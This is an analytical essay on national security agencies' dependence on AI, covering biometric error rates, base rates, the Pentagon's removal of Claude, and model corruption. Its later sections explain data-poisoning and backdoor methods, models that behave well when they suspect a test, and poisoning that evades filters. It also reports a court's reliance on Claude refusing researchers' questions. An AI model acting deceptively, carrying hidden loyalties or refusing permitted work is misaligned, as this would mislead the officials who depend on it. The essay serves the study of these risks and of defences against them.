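# National security's dependence on AI and the consequences of corrupted AI judgements

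## From machine output to state judgement

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) in national security to check travellers at borders, identify people by face or fingerprint, analyse intelligence and choose military targets. Each system returns a result, such as a match, a score, a ranking or a written summary, and an official then draws a conclusion from it and acts. The result is the machine output. The conclusion, for example "this man overstayed his visa" or "this building is a military site", is the state judgement. The judgement can be wrong even when the output is correct, and an error in the output may do no harm if somebody catches it in time.

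### One traveller, from photograph to record

In a final rule in the Federal Register (2025), the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) allows its border agency, Customs and Border Protection (CBP), to photograph every non-citizen who enters or leaves the United States. The rule describes the check that a visitor goes through when flying home.

By the time he reaches the gate, CBP has pictures of him from his visa, his arrival and perhaps earlier trips. The airline sends CBP its passenger list in advance, and CBP uses it to assemble a "gallery", a small set of stored photographs of the people due on that flight.

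To train the model that compares the faces, a developer generally feeds a neural network many photographs of known people and adjusts it until pictures of the same person produce similar strings of numbers and pictures of different people produce dissimilar ones. CBP calls such a string a template. Training usually happens long before the trip and outside the agency, on pictures of people other than the traveler, so officers at the airport depend on how well it was done.

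At the gate, a camera takes a new photograph. CBP's matching service turns it into a template and searches the gallery. If it finds a match, the visitor boards, and with some airlines his face replaces the boarding pass. If it finds none, the airline's agent should check his passport by hand, and a CBP enforcement team gets a notice on a mobile device. Officers may then come to the gate, interview him and take his fingerprints. He travels if they find nothing against him; otherwise, they may escort him away for further questioning. DHS concedes in the Federal Register that mismatches have in some cases led to improper delays and "other adverse consequences".

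The record outlasts the trip because DHS wants the photographs to confirm departures and find people who overstayed. It also wants to be able to connect a child's immigration records with the same person's records as an adult. An incorrect entry can therefore later reach an official who had no part in the original check, including one in another agency or country. In the European Union, each member state has a Passenger Information Unit that screens airline booking data. According to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2020), these units pass the data of selected passengers to police and other authorities in their own country, and answer requests from their counterparts in other member states.

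### Systems that score and systems that write

The face matcher is one of many systems that classify or match. Others search fingerprints, pick out vehicles in drone footage, or rate cargo for risk. Each takes an input and returns a score. The system raises an alert only if the score exceeds a threshold that someone has set.

London's Metropolitan Police park vans with cameras in busy streets and compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. The system raises an alert when the similarity score for two faces reaches a set threshold. The force's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) reports that on 6 January 2026 in Ilford, the cameras captured an estimated 18,285 faces, the watchlist held 16,843 people and the threshold was 0.64. The system raised twelve alerts, and the police counted all twelve as correct. They made seven arrests, recorded another outcome in two cases and took no action in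 three, so officers still have to decide what to do after a correct alert. A score of 0.64 is a point on the system's own scale of similarity, not a 64% chance that two faces belong to one person. Only testing can show how often scores above it are wrong.

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word, and it writes prose by repeating that prediction. Training material alone is of limited use to an intelligence agency, whose own files are secret and change daily. A system for analysts therefore usually adds a search step. When an analyst asks a question, a search program picks out the documents that look most relevant, and the model receives them along with the question before writing its answer. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation.

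Suppose an analyst asks such a system what the agency knows about the visitor at the gate. His file holds forty documents, and the search step returns eight. The model produces three paragraphs from them. One sentence may confuse him with a namesake, and another may turn an informant's "may have met" into "met". A report that clears him may be among the thirty-two documents the model never received. The text comes with no score, so there is no threshold to raise, and a sentence with no support in the file reads just like one based on three reports. The analyst can ask the model how confident it is, but the number it gives is just more generated text until someone has tested such numbers against known answers. References help the analyst catch invented claims, because the analyst can check them against the documents, but they help much less with omissions.

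### False alerts and missed cases

Scoring systems can make two kinds of error. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests face recognition software, calls them the false negative, or "miss", and the false positive, in which the software wrongly links a person to somebody else's record. Adjusting the threshold makes one rarer and the other more common. When a system looks for wanted people, a false positive is an alert for the wrong person, and a false negative is a failure to detect a wanted person.

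At a boarding gate, by contrast, an officer steps in when the system finds no match. DHS says its match rate is above 98%. On a flight with 300 passengers, a rate of exactly 98% would leave six people unmatched, and on nearly every flight all six would be who they claim to be. A false match lets an impostor board without being stopped.

Much also depends on how many records the system searches. Verification checks whether a person matches one claimed identity, such as the one in their passport. Identification searches many records to find out who, if anyone, the person is. The EU's AI Act, as set out in the European Commission's *Article 3*, makes the same distinction. When someone crosses a land border on foot, there is no passenger list, and CBP verifies in the strict sense by comparing the camera image with the passport photograph. Its gate check is a hybrid. DHS calls it verification,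 and it is meant to confirm who the traveller is, but technically it searches a gallery.

Every extra record adds another chance of a false match. If the false match rate is the same across groups of people, a NIST formula estimates the share of searches that return a false positive by multiplying the number of records by the false match rate for a single comparison. Take software that wrongly pairs two strangers once in a million comparisons. With a gallery of 300 passengers, 0.03% of searches return a false positive. With a watchlist of 16,843, 1.7% do. With a database of ten million, the formula gives a count rather than a share, an average of ten wrong people per search. DHS justifies its small galleries by the time they save, but they also reduce false matches. The Ilford deployment compared 18,285 faces against 16,843 records, roughly 308 million comparisons, with no false alert, so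 the software's false match rate at that threshold must be far below one in a million. Operators of large searches have to set strict thresholds, which make the software miss more true matches.

### Base rates

How much an official should trust an alert depends on both the system's error rates and the base rate, which is the share of those checked who really are what the system is meant to detect.

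Suppose 1,000,000 travellers pass a checkpoint and 100 of them are wanted, a base rate of 0.01%. The system flags 98% of wanted travellers and 0.1% of everyone else.

- Of the 100 wanted travellers, it flags 98 and misses 2.
- Of the 999,900 others, it flags 0.1%, which is about 1,000.
- That makes about 1,098 alerts, of which 98 are right: about 9%.

An officer who hears that the system is "98% accurate" and concludes that a flagged traveller is 98% likely to be wanted overestimates that likelihood by a factor of eleven.

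In general, let *b* be the base rate, *d* the share of wanted people whom the system flags, and *f* the share of others whom it flags. Then

share of alerts that are right = (*d* × *b*) / (*d* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*)).

The same rule is easier to remember in terms of odds. An alert multiplies the odds that a person is wanted by *d*/*f*, which here is 0.98/0.001, or 980. Before the alert the odds were 1 to 9,999, and afterwards they are about 1 to 10. The alert is strong evidence, but the flagged traveller is still probably not wanted, because the odds started so low. If the same system were used on a group in which one person in ten is wanted, 99% of its alerts would be right.

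Moving the threshold changes *d* and *f* together. The middle row below is the example above, and the error rates in the other two rows are made up to show the direction of the change.

| Threshold | Wanted flagged | Others flagged | True alerts | Missed cases | False alerts | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 99% | 1% | 99 | 1 | 9,999 | about 1% |
| As in the example | 98% | 0.1% | 98 | 2 | about 1,000 | about 9% |
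| Higher | 90% | 0.01% | 90 | 10 | about 100 | about 47% |

Choosing a row is a policy decision, even where it looks like a technical setting, because no row is correct in itself. Moving from the middle row to the bottom one spares about 900 innocent people an alert but lets eight more wanted people through. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the wanted people might do and what officials do to the people they stop.

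The top row happens to match an example that EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, published against the screening of airline passengers, in which 10,098 people trigger the system and 99 of them are terrorists. Real passenger screening has only somewhat better figures. EU states compare booking data with police databases and with preset criteria, such as an oddly long and expensive route or luggage that does not suit the length of the stay. These criteria are rules rather than a trained model, but the same arithmetic applies. Staff must review every hit by hand. In 2019, according to the European Commission, automated processing picked out 0.59% of passengers and staff passed on 0.11% after review, so they dropped about four hits in five. In 2018 the rates were 0.25% and 0.04%, which means they dropped about five in six. EDRi's *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go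 on, says EU’s highest court* reports that the EU's Court of Justice cited the same proportion of false identifications in a 2022 judgment.

EDRi takes that proportion as proof that the method is unfit for its purpose, while the Commission describes the same narrowing as targeted results. The figures alone cannot settle this, because the disagreement is about how much harm a false alert does. If a clerk compares two dates of birth and discards the hit before the plane lands, the passenger loses very little. This assumes the clerk actually checks the hit and does not fall into automation bias, the tendency to accept what the screen shows.

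The heise online article *BKA* (the initials of Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office, which runs the screening) reports what happened after the hits in 2024, using figures the government gave to parliament. Screening 153.7 million passengers produced 207,409 database hits and 6,831 pattern hits. Staff reviewed them all and forwarded 89,982, or 42%. The police made 1,525 arrests. The other forwarded cases can't be counted as false alerts, because 67,059 of them came from searches for objects, whose results nobody evaluated, and thousands more led to measures short of arrest, such as covert observation. The figures also exclude missed cases. An agency can count its false alerts by checking each alert, but these checks don't reveal wanted people who never triggered one.

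Published error rates need the same care, because "false alert rate" can mean either the share of scanned faces that are wrongly flagged or the share of alerts that are wrong. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reported that the Metropolitan Police gave its rate as 0.0003% of more than three million faces, or about ten people. The South West Londoner took a rate of 0.56% for 2025 from the force's deployment records, down from 87.5% in 2020. These figures only make sense as shares of alerts, because cameras don't wrongly flag seven in eight passers-by. The share of alerts is the one that matters to an officer responding to an alert, and it can be very high even when the share of faces is tiny. Police at London railway stations scanned over 330,000 faces in a pilot and got one alert, which was false, according to the campaign group Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert,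 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). That is again about 0.0003% of faces, and 100% of alerts. One alert is too few to judge the software by, but it shows how false alerts can outnumber correct ones when hardly anyone who walks past is on the watchlist.

### The argument in five premises

All the mistakes so far are ordinary errors, the kind that a working system makes and that its tests can measure. Corruption is a fault in the data, model or software that the operators do not know about, whether it got there by accident or by design. The worry about corrupted AI in national security rests on five premises:

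1. Some security functions depend on AI, in that agencies could no longer perform them at the required volume or speed without it.
2. Accidents or adversaries can corrupt the systems that perform these functions.
3. Such corruption can escape testing.
4. Officials act on the outputs without an independent check.
5. The person wronged cannot get the mistake corrected in time.

If all five premises hold for the same system, a hidden fault can lead to a wrongful accusation, a detention or an attack before anyone can stop it. If one does not hold, the sequence stops at that point, at least for that system. The premises about officials and about correction can be tested without a corrupted system, because a false match looks the same to the officer at the gate and to the traveller whether or not the system was sabotaged.

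## What it means to depend on AI

The first premise is that some security functions depend on AI. Figures on how many officials have an AI tool cannot establish this, because an agency may use a tool every day and still be able to stop using it tomorrow.

### Use, reliance and dependence

An agency uses an AI system when its staff run it in their work. It relies on the system when staff would decide more slowly or differently without its outputs. It depends on the system when staff could no longer do the job at the required volume or speed without it. An analyst who asks a model to summarise a report she has already read is using it. If she reads the summary instead of the report, she is relying on it. Her office depends on the model once the office has to cover ten times as many reports as its staff could read.

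Login records are enough to show that an agency uses an AI system. The agency can detect reliance by withholding the output from some staff and comparing their decisions with those of colleagues who saw it. It can test dependence directly by switching the system off and seeing whether the work still keeps pace. Few agencies will try that at a live border, so the evidence is usually indirect: whether enough staff still know the manual method, and whether the law or the workload now presupposes the system.

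Whether an agency could handle its required workload without AI is partly a matter of arithmetic. If *s* officers each work *h* hours a day and need *t* hours for one case by hand, they can clear *s* × *h* / *t* cases a day. For example, 200 officers who work eight-hour shifts and need two minutes per traveller can clear 48,000 travellers a day. An airport with that many officers and 40,000 daily arrivals could go back to manual checks, while one with 90,000 would need 175 more officers. Deciding what workload is "required" is harder. A statute may oblige the agency to handle every case, or the agency may have set itself that target only because the software made it possible, in which case it could lower the target.

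Searching a large database of faces or fingerprints passes these tests most clearly. An examiner who compared one pair every second without a break would need about 116 days to go through ten million records. Examiners can check the shortlist that the software returns, but they can no longer produce it themselves. Fingerprint bureaus used to produce shortlists by employing large staffs of clerks to sort cards into classes of similar patterns. Live face recognition in the street is a weaker case, because no law obliges the police to compare every passer-by with a watchlist, and they could stop without neglecting a duty. But people could not take over the work at the same scale. At one comparison per second, a person would need nearly ten years to match what the London police cameras in Ilford did in a single day.

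Border control depends only partly on AI. At the boarding gate, staff still check passengers manually when the camera finds no match. However, the law governing the EU's Entry/Exit System, which records visitors' faces and fingerprints, presupposes biometric matching. Depending on computers is also not always the same as depending on AI. Germany could not screen its air passengers by hand, but it screens them with database searches and fixed rules that involve no trained model.

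Intelligence analysts managed without language models until very recently. The US military began using Anthropic's Claude models only in 2024, according to the court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Any analyst with more than a few years' service learned the job without them. Some analysts now rely heavily on such models, but this falls short of dependence.

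How much military targeting depends on AI varies with the pace of the war. Palantir operates Maven, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence and finding targets. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, claims that planning a day of 1,000 strikes used to take 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours, as Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* reports. Assuming 40-hour weeks, this would cut human planning time from four hours per strike to about 14 seconds. If he is right, a commander needs the software to carry out 1,000 strikes a day but not to carry out ten. However, Palantir sells the software, and the figure does not show how well anyone checked the targets.

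### What adoption figures measure

In December 2025, the US Department of Defense announced GenAI.mil, a platform it planned to offer to more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors, according to Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. The platform started with Google's Gemini, and the department added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on 31 August 2026. All three are cleared for sensitive but unclassified material. The department expects ChatGPT to help with planning, policy, logistics and administrative documents, and staff can also use it for chores such as travel forms. The three million figure is the department's intended reach and does not show how many people log in, or whether any would struggle if the platform closed.

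*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes two anonymous officials with access to AI. One refuses to see staff about any work until they have run it through AI at least once, partly to force them to learn. The other pays for Claude at home and can finish work there in 20 minutes that takes four hours on government systems, because the official platform cannot build agents or work inside an inbox. The first official's rule increases AI use whether or not the work needs it. The second official has more reason to rely on AI but mostly can't at work.

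In *AI Integrity*, a policy report on hidden tampering with AI models, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) cite an Ernst & Young survey in which 64% of US federal employees used AI daily or several times a week. Their summary gives this as over 60% using it "daily", a stronger claim than the survey supports. They also report that the potential value of the Defense Department's AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year to August 2023, while the number of contracts rose from 254 to 657. Potential value is what the department might eventually spend, and these figures predate most of the military's use of language models.

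Official inventories of AI systems don't show how much an agency depends on them. DHS publishes a list of its AI uses that gives each system's purpose and stage of development. A face matcher that checks every departing traveller and a chatbot that drafts emails would each count as one entry. To show dependence, an inventory would also have to record what staff would do if the system failed, how many of them still practise that method, and how soon the backlog would do harm. Inventories also leave out secret work. US intelligence agencies do not have to publish such a list, and the EU's AI Act exempts systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes. Public counts are therefore least complete for intelligence analysis and targeting.

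### The order to stop using Claude

The closest thing to a test of withdrawing AI began in February 2026, when the US government ordered its military to stop using a language model one day before a war started.

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025 (Minevich, 2026, *Anthropic just sued the Pentagon*). Until early 2026, Claude was the only language model publicly known to run on classified networks, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* It ran on top of existing software, where it summarized large amounts of material, and had no connection to weapons.

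Anthropic's terms barred the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, told it to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts what followed, based on a later court opinion. On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the term, and on 26 February it refused. The next day President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Claude, and Hegseth gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally found that Claude posed a "significant supply chain risk", and on 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its removal within 180 days.

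Such a designation lets the department keep a supplier out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it. The government usually reserves it for companies from countries it regards as adversaries. The department denied any interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement, but it objected to a supplier placing any limit on lawful uses.

In a March filing quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*, government lawyers also argued that Anthropic could "attempt to disable its technology or preemptively alter the behavior of its model" before or during a war if it felt the military was crossing its red lines. The argument presupposes that the military depends a good deal on the model, since a supplier's power to switch off a tool matters little to a unit that can work without it.

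Anthropic (2026) filed its appeal brief on 22 April. According to Axios' *Anthropic*, the company answered that once the Pentagon has deployed a model, Anthropic cannot see how the military uses it, has no technical means of controlling it and holds no "kill switch". The Pentagon can also test each model before deploying it.

A trained model is essentially a very large file of numbers. Once a copy runs on a network that its developer can't reach, the developer can neither edit it nor turn it off. But this limits the developer's control only after delivery. The developer chose how to train the model, and it also makes the next version, which the customer will probably want. The government eventually dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the deployed model, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, but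 the government still won in one of the two courts.

The government had invoked two laws, which led to two cases. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August and permanently blocked the designation made under one law, finding it to be unlawful retaliation for the company's public statements. On 25 September the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* attributes much of the difference between the rulings to the laws' wording. The law in the California case concerns the risk that an "adversary" compromises a system, whereas the law in the D.C. case covers "any person" who might sabotage or otherwise manipulate it.

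The D.C. majority thought it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority also relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. The majority accepted as reasonable the department's fear that a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths. Anthropic had since resolved the problems with refusals, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Hegseth never found that the company had acted maliciously, and the majority held that he did not have to. The ruling is therefore evidence that a supplier can influence a model the military relies on, but not that Anthropic corrupted one.

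Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree. In the meantime, the department may keep Claude out of its systems.

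### What it took to replace Claude

Installing a different model on a classified network takes minutes, according to Scientific American, but the work around it is slower. Technicians have to disconnect the old model from each program that uses it, and the new one needs security approval before it handles classified material. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, told the magazine that even installing Microsoft Office on such a network "takes months and months and months".

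Staff also have to relearn which answers to distrust. Each model makes different mistakes, and people who had used Claude for months knew which of its answers to double-check. Kahn worries that they will keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement makes new ones. If so, changing models weakens human checking just when staff know the new system least.

The department missed its deadline. On 10 September its technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved and that everything on Maven had moved "months ago". On 5 October, 220 days after Hegseth's order, the department told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. But several people familiar with the matter told the BBC that Claude had been in use as late as the week before, in intelligence work and in operations against Iran, and multiple sources described it as embedded in Maven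 (republished by MyJoyOnline as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*). These accounts conflict with Michael's unless he and the sources meant different parts of Maven. Michael had an interest in presenting the move as nearly finished, and several of the BBC's sources spoke anonymously, so it remains uncertain when Maven stopped using Claude.

Even the October statement may be too sweeping. *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a news item reposted by Freedom Bunker, reports that Michael was asked on television in November whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. He answered "Not for sort of war activities, not for our supply chain activities", which does not rule out other uses.

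The delay suggests heavy reliance, because the government kept using the product through months of conflict even though its own lawyers had called it an unacceptable risk. But the delay does not prove that the military could not have stopped sooner, since slow approvals and tangled software would also delay removing even a tool that nobody needed.

The department replaced Claude with models from OpenAI, xAI, Google and Nvidia rather than going back to working by hand, and Sankar maintains that the change did not disrupt operations. Michael reported that Maven users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster. Both men had reasons to praise the result, but if they are even roughly right, the military did not depend on Claude in particular and could change supplier in about seven months, given notice. Its ability to manage without any language model remains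 untested, as does its ability to cope with suddenly losing one during an operation, which the government's lawyers had warned about.

### The case for adoption and the objections to it

The best argument for using AI in security work is the amount of material to be analysed. The BBC's sources described Claude as a critical tool for sorting through vast quantities of information, and Maven holds satellite images and drone footage as well as text. When a file would otherwise go unread, even a system that makes frequent mistakes may find things that everyone would have missed. Speed also matters, because a warning has to arrive before an attack to be useful.

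Defenders of AI can add that people make mistakes too. An officer comparing faces with passports gets tired, and a fair test compares the software with that officer rather than with perfection. Suppose officers working by hand wrongly stop one traveller in 200, and officers with software wrongly stop one in 400. Among a million travellers, refusing the software would mean 2,500 more wrongful stops. This argument is strong where someone has measured both rates on the same task, but without that measurement the software's benefit is only an assumption.

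These benefits also create dependence. An agency that can read ten times as much tends to collect more or to let staff go, and either change makes it harder to return to the old method. A system that was easy to abandon in its first year may be nearly impossible to abandon by its tenth, even if no one decided to make it permanent.

Dependence on AI can become dependence on a few companies. Michael called it a mistake for the Pentagon to have been "solely reliant on one model", regardless of its quarrel with Anthropic. The department now wants several models so that no single supplier can lock it in. But few companies make models at this level, and excluding one narrows the choice further. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that seventeen former officials asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling. They warned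 that it could limit the government's access to advanced AI, and pointed to the Pentagon's continuing interest in Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced cybersecurity skills.

A new supplier may also want similar limits. OpenAI agreed to work on the military's classified networks within hours of Anthropic's exclusion, then added restrictions on surveillance after protests from the public and its own staff, according to Scientific American. Whichever models the Pentagon chooses, much of its intelligence work still runs through one platform, Maven, which some allies also use to share intelligence with Washington. A government can reduce the risk of being cut off by running open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public, on its own machines. It then keeps a working copy whatever the supplier does, but that copy still contains any faults introduced during training.

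Lost skills are a slower problem. Claude spent roughly two years in the department, so in 2026 most experienced analysts could still remember working without it. Recruits who start now will not have that experience unless someone trains them in the manual method and gives them time to practise. Requiring every product to go through AI teaches analysts a useful skill, but it also takes away their chances to practise the old one. If nobody has practised a manual fallback for five years, it may fail when an agency needs it, even though it is still in the rules.

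The objection to AI dependence most relevant to corruption is that a model's mistakes repeat across its users. Suppose two analysts read the same report separately, and each has a 5% chance of misreading it. If their errors are independent, both are wrong 0.25% of the time, and when only one is wrong, their disagreement reveals the mistake. Suppose instead that both accept a summary from the same model, which is wrong 5% of the time. They are then both wrong twenty times as often, and they never disagree. Each analyst is still right 95% of the time, but the second opinion no longer helps catch mistakes.

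Banerjee and Aarne extend this to whole governments. A compromised system in daily use across several departments could lead intelligence analysts to underestimate an adversary while also biasing policymakers' briefings, so that each office appears to confirm the other. They describe this as a danger to prepare for and do not claim it has happened. Using several models helps only if they make mistakes on different cases, and models trained on much of the same public text may make the same mistakes.

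## What corruption is and whether it can be detected

When two analysts trust the same AI summary and it turns out to be wrong, the model may be unreliable on that kind of question, or somebody may have altered the model. The second premise is that accidents or adversaries can corrupt the systems behind security functions. It concerns only faults that the operators do not know about.

### Error, bias, accident and tampering

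It would be an ordinary error if the camera failed to match the visitor flying home because he had grown a beard since his visa photograph. The agency knows that the software misses about 2% of travellers, and he would be one of them.

Suppose the software misses 1% of travellers from one region and 5% from another. If nine in ten travellers come from the first region, the average miss rate is 1.4%, and a test that reports only the average hides the difference. This difference is called bias against a group, whatever its cause. If the agency has measured the gap, the extra misses are ordinary errors that fall unevenly. If they come from a shortage of training photographs that nobody noticed, they are also accidental corruption.

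Accidental corruption can spoil a judgement even when the AI works perfectly. Suppose the camera matches the visitor correctly, but a merger of two databases has mixed up his file with a namesake's, so the system records his departure in the wrong one. Months later an official finds no sign that he left and concludes that he overstayed. Records can also become false because nobody updates them, as when a list of military sites still includes a building that the army sold five years ago.

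If an enemy of the visitor had bribed a clerk to move the departure record, the official would see the same screen. This would be tampering, which differs from the botched merger only in intent. An investigator would have to look for evidence of intent in access logs, payments or messages, because the output doesn't show it.

Whether a fault counts as corruption or ordinary error depends on what the operators know. If the agency discovers the mixed-up files and keeps using them, the fault is no longer hidden, so later false accusations count as ordinary error, even though they do just as much harm and the agency is more to blame for them.

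An enemy can also exploit a flaw that nobody planted. A model that picks out military lorries in drone footage might be trained on pictures in which, by chance, nearly every civilian lorry had an orange tarpaulin. It could then learn to treat orange tarpaulins as a sign of a civilian vehicle. At first this would cause a few scattered mistakes. But if the enemy noticed, it could cover its own lorries in orange and drive past unreported. The accidental flaw would then work like a backdoor, because the enemy would decide when the model failed. Error rates measured before the enemy noticed would be a poor guide to error rates afterwards.

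### Where tampering can enter

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, spent several years in its TrojAI programme looking for ways to find hidden backdoors, which it calls trojans, in trained models. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes several points at which an attacker could insert one.

One way to corrupt a model is through its training data. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers of language models use text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Some large datasets are lists of web addresses, so a developer who downloads one gets whatever those sites hold that day, even if the sites have changed owners since someone compiled the list. In the next stage, post-training, developers use smaller and mostly private datasets to teach the model how to behave.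 Banerjee and Aarne point out that an outsider can poison the public text but can't tell whether the poison will survive filtering. Poisoning the private data usually takes an insider, who can study the filters first. They also suspect that companies vet the private data less carefully than the public text.

An agency that obtains a finished model from someone else inherits any earlier tampering. In a demonstration called PoisonGPT, researchers showed that an attacker could trick people into downloading an altered model by publishing it under a name very close to a trusted one. Companies that host models for many customers are another weak point. Reese and colleagues report that the security firm Wiz found flaws in SAP and Hugging Face services that could have let an intruder reach other customers' models.

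An attacker can also alter a model's inputs during use without changing the model itself, for instance by putting a marking on a vehicle or planting a false article where an analyst's search program will find it. Planting the article counts as data poisoning even though no training takes place, because the model looks up information in the poisoned material.

Finally, an insider may already have permission to change the data or the model. Reuters cited a Chinese news report that an intern at ByteDance sabotaged model training by altering code. Most of the other insider cases in the IARPA report, at Tesla, Google and Yahoo, are allegations of theft. They show that employees can reach valuable AI systems, but not that they tampered with them. Banerjee and Aarne worry about senior executives as well as junior staff, because a chief executive can often override security controls and explain away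 unusual access.

### From degraded performance to secret loyalty

The crudest form of tampering makes a model worse, for example slower or less accurate. Banerjee and Aarne call this sabotage and expect ordinary performance tests to catch it. They thought states were unlikely to try it yet, partly because AI was not central to developing weapons. Maven's role in planning strikes on Iran weakens that reason.

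A slanted model might favour one government whenever it discusses foreign policy. Because the slant recurs across answers, an evaluator can find it by asking many politically sensitive questions. Measuring it is harder, because the evaluator must decide what a neutral answer would be. It is also hard to remove, since developers can rarely trace it to particular documents among the trillions of words in the training data. A slant may also be accidental. If most of the available text about a border dispute comes from one side, a model may repeat that side's account.

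A backdoor stays hidden until its trigger appears. Researchers have built many backdoors. In one experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, a model wrote secure code when the prompt indicated the year was 2023 and inserted security flaws when it indicated 2024. The behaviour survived later safety training. In some cases, training the model against bad behaviour taught it to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to find.

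A model with a secret loyalty would need no trigger. It would pursue somebody else's interests wherever it saw a chance, and behave well when it suspected a test. This is still a forecast. Banerjee and Aarne judged that the models of the time lacked the intelligence, independence and awareness of their own situation to scheme in this way, but might gain these abilities in the near future. They think an attacker could use the same method as for a backdoor, but would need a more capable model. They doubt that poisoned web pages could instil anything so precise, and an insider with access to post-training would have a better chance.

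Their illustration of the danger is fictional and involves a backdoor rather than a loyalty. In the story, set in 2028, Chinese intelligence poisons the training data of a popular American coding model, which then inserts subtle bugs only when it works on American software. Each part has some precedent in experiments or espionage, but nobody has shown that all of them would work together against a leading developer.

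### What 250 documents can do

Earlier experiments measured poison as a percentage of the training data. Zhang and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of a model's pretraining text, and three of the four behaviours they planted measurably survived post-training. If an attack's success depends on this percentage, larger models are harder to poison because they train on more text. At 0.1%, an attacker would have to poison 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in a training set of 100 trillion.

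Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attack's success depends on the percentage of training data that is poisoned. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each model received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio, so the largest saw more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random points. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times, producing 72 models.

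Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The researchers wanted a model that wrote normally until the trigger appeared and then produced gibberish. To measure this, they compared the perplexity of the model's writing with and without the trigger. Perplexity rises as text becomes harder to predict, and an increase of 50 already meant visibly broken text.

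The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training text. It failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

One objection is that producing gibberish is a very simple behaviour and easy to notice. An intelligence agency has more to fear from a model that quietly plays down one country's troop movements. Souly and colleagues accept that they studied a narrow set of behaviours and that more complex ones may need more data. They also trained an existing model of 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German at a trigger, and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, which had already been through post-training, to answer harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. In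 both cases, the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data. In the second, raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. This weakens the objection, because answering a forbidden question is more complex than producing gibberish. It doesn't remove it, because the harmful answers came from poisoned fine-tuning data, to which an outsider would seldom have access.

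The experiment differs from a working attack in two further ways. First, more training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor, and the researchers did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the kind of post-training that commercial models receive. They say they did not demonstrate a complete attack. Second, the largest model had 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Banerjee and Aarne extrapolate well beyond that size when they take the result to suggest that a few documents can poison models "of any size". The trend supports them, but nobody has published such an experiment on a leading model, which would be very expensive.

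If the trend holds, filtering will not be enough. If a filter removes 99.9% of poisoned documents, an attacker has to plant 250,000 for 250 to get through. That is a lot of work, but Banerjee and Aarne calculate that the planted documents would make up only about 0.0003% of a 100-trillion-token training set. An attacker who knows the filter could get a larger share through by writing documents it tends to miss.

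More recent attacks are designed to make poisoned training data hard to detect. In one called Phantom Transfer, researchers told an AI judge how the attack worked and what the planted behaviour looked like, and the judge still failed to filter out the poisoned examples. In another, the model learned both the trigger and the bad behaviour by generalising from examples that contained neither. Banerjee and Aarne know of no technique that detects either kind of poison in the data, so a defender who cannot be sure the data is clean has to examine the finished model.

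### Why accuracy tests miss a rare trigger

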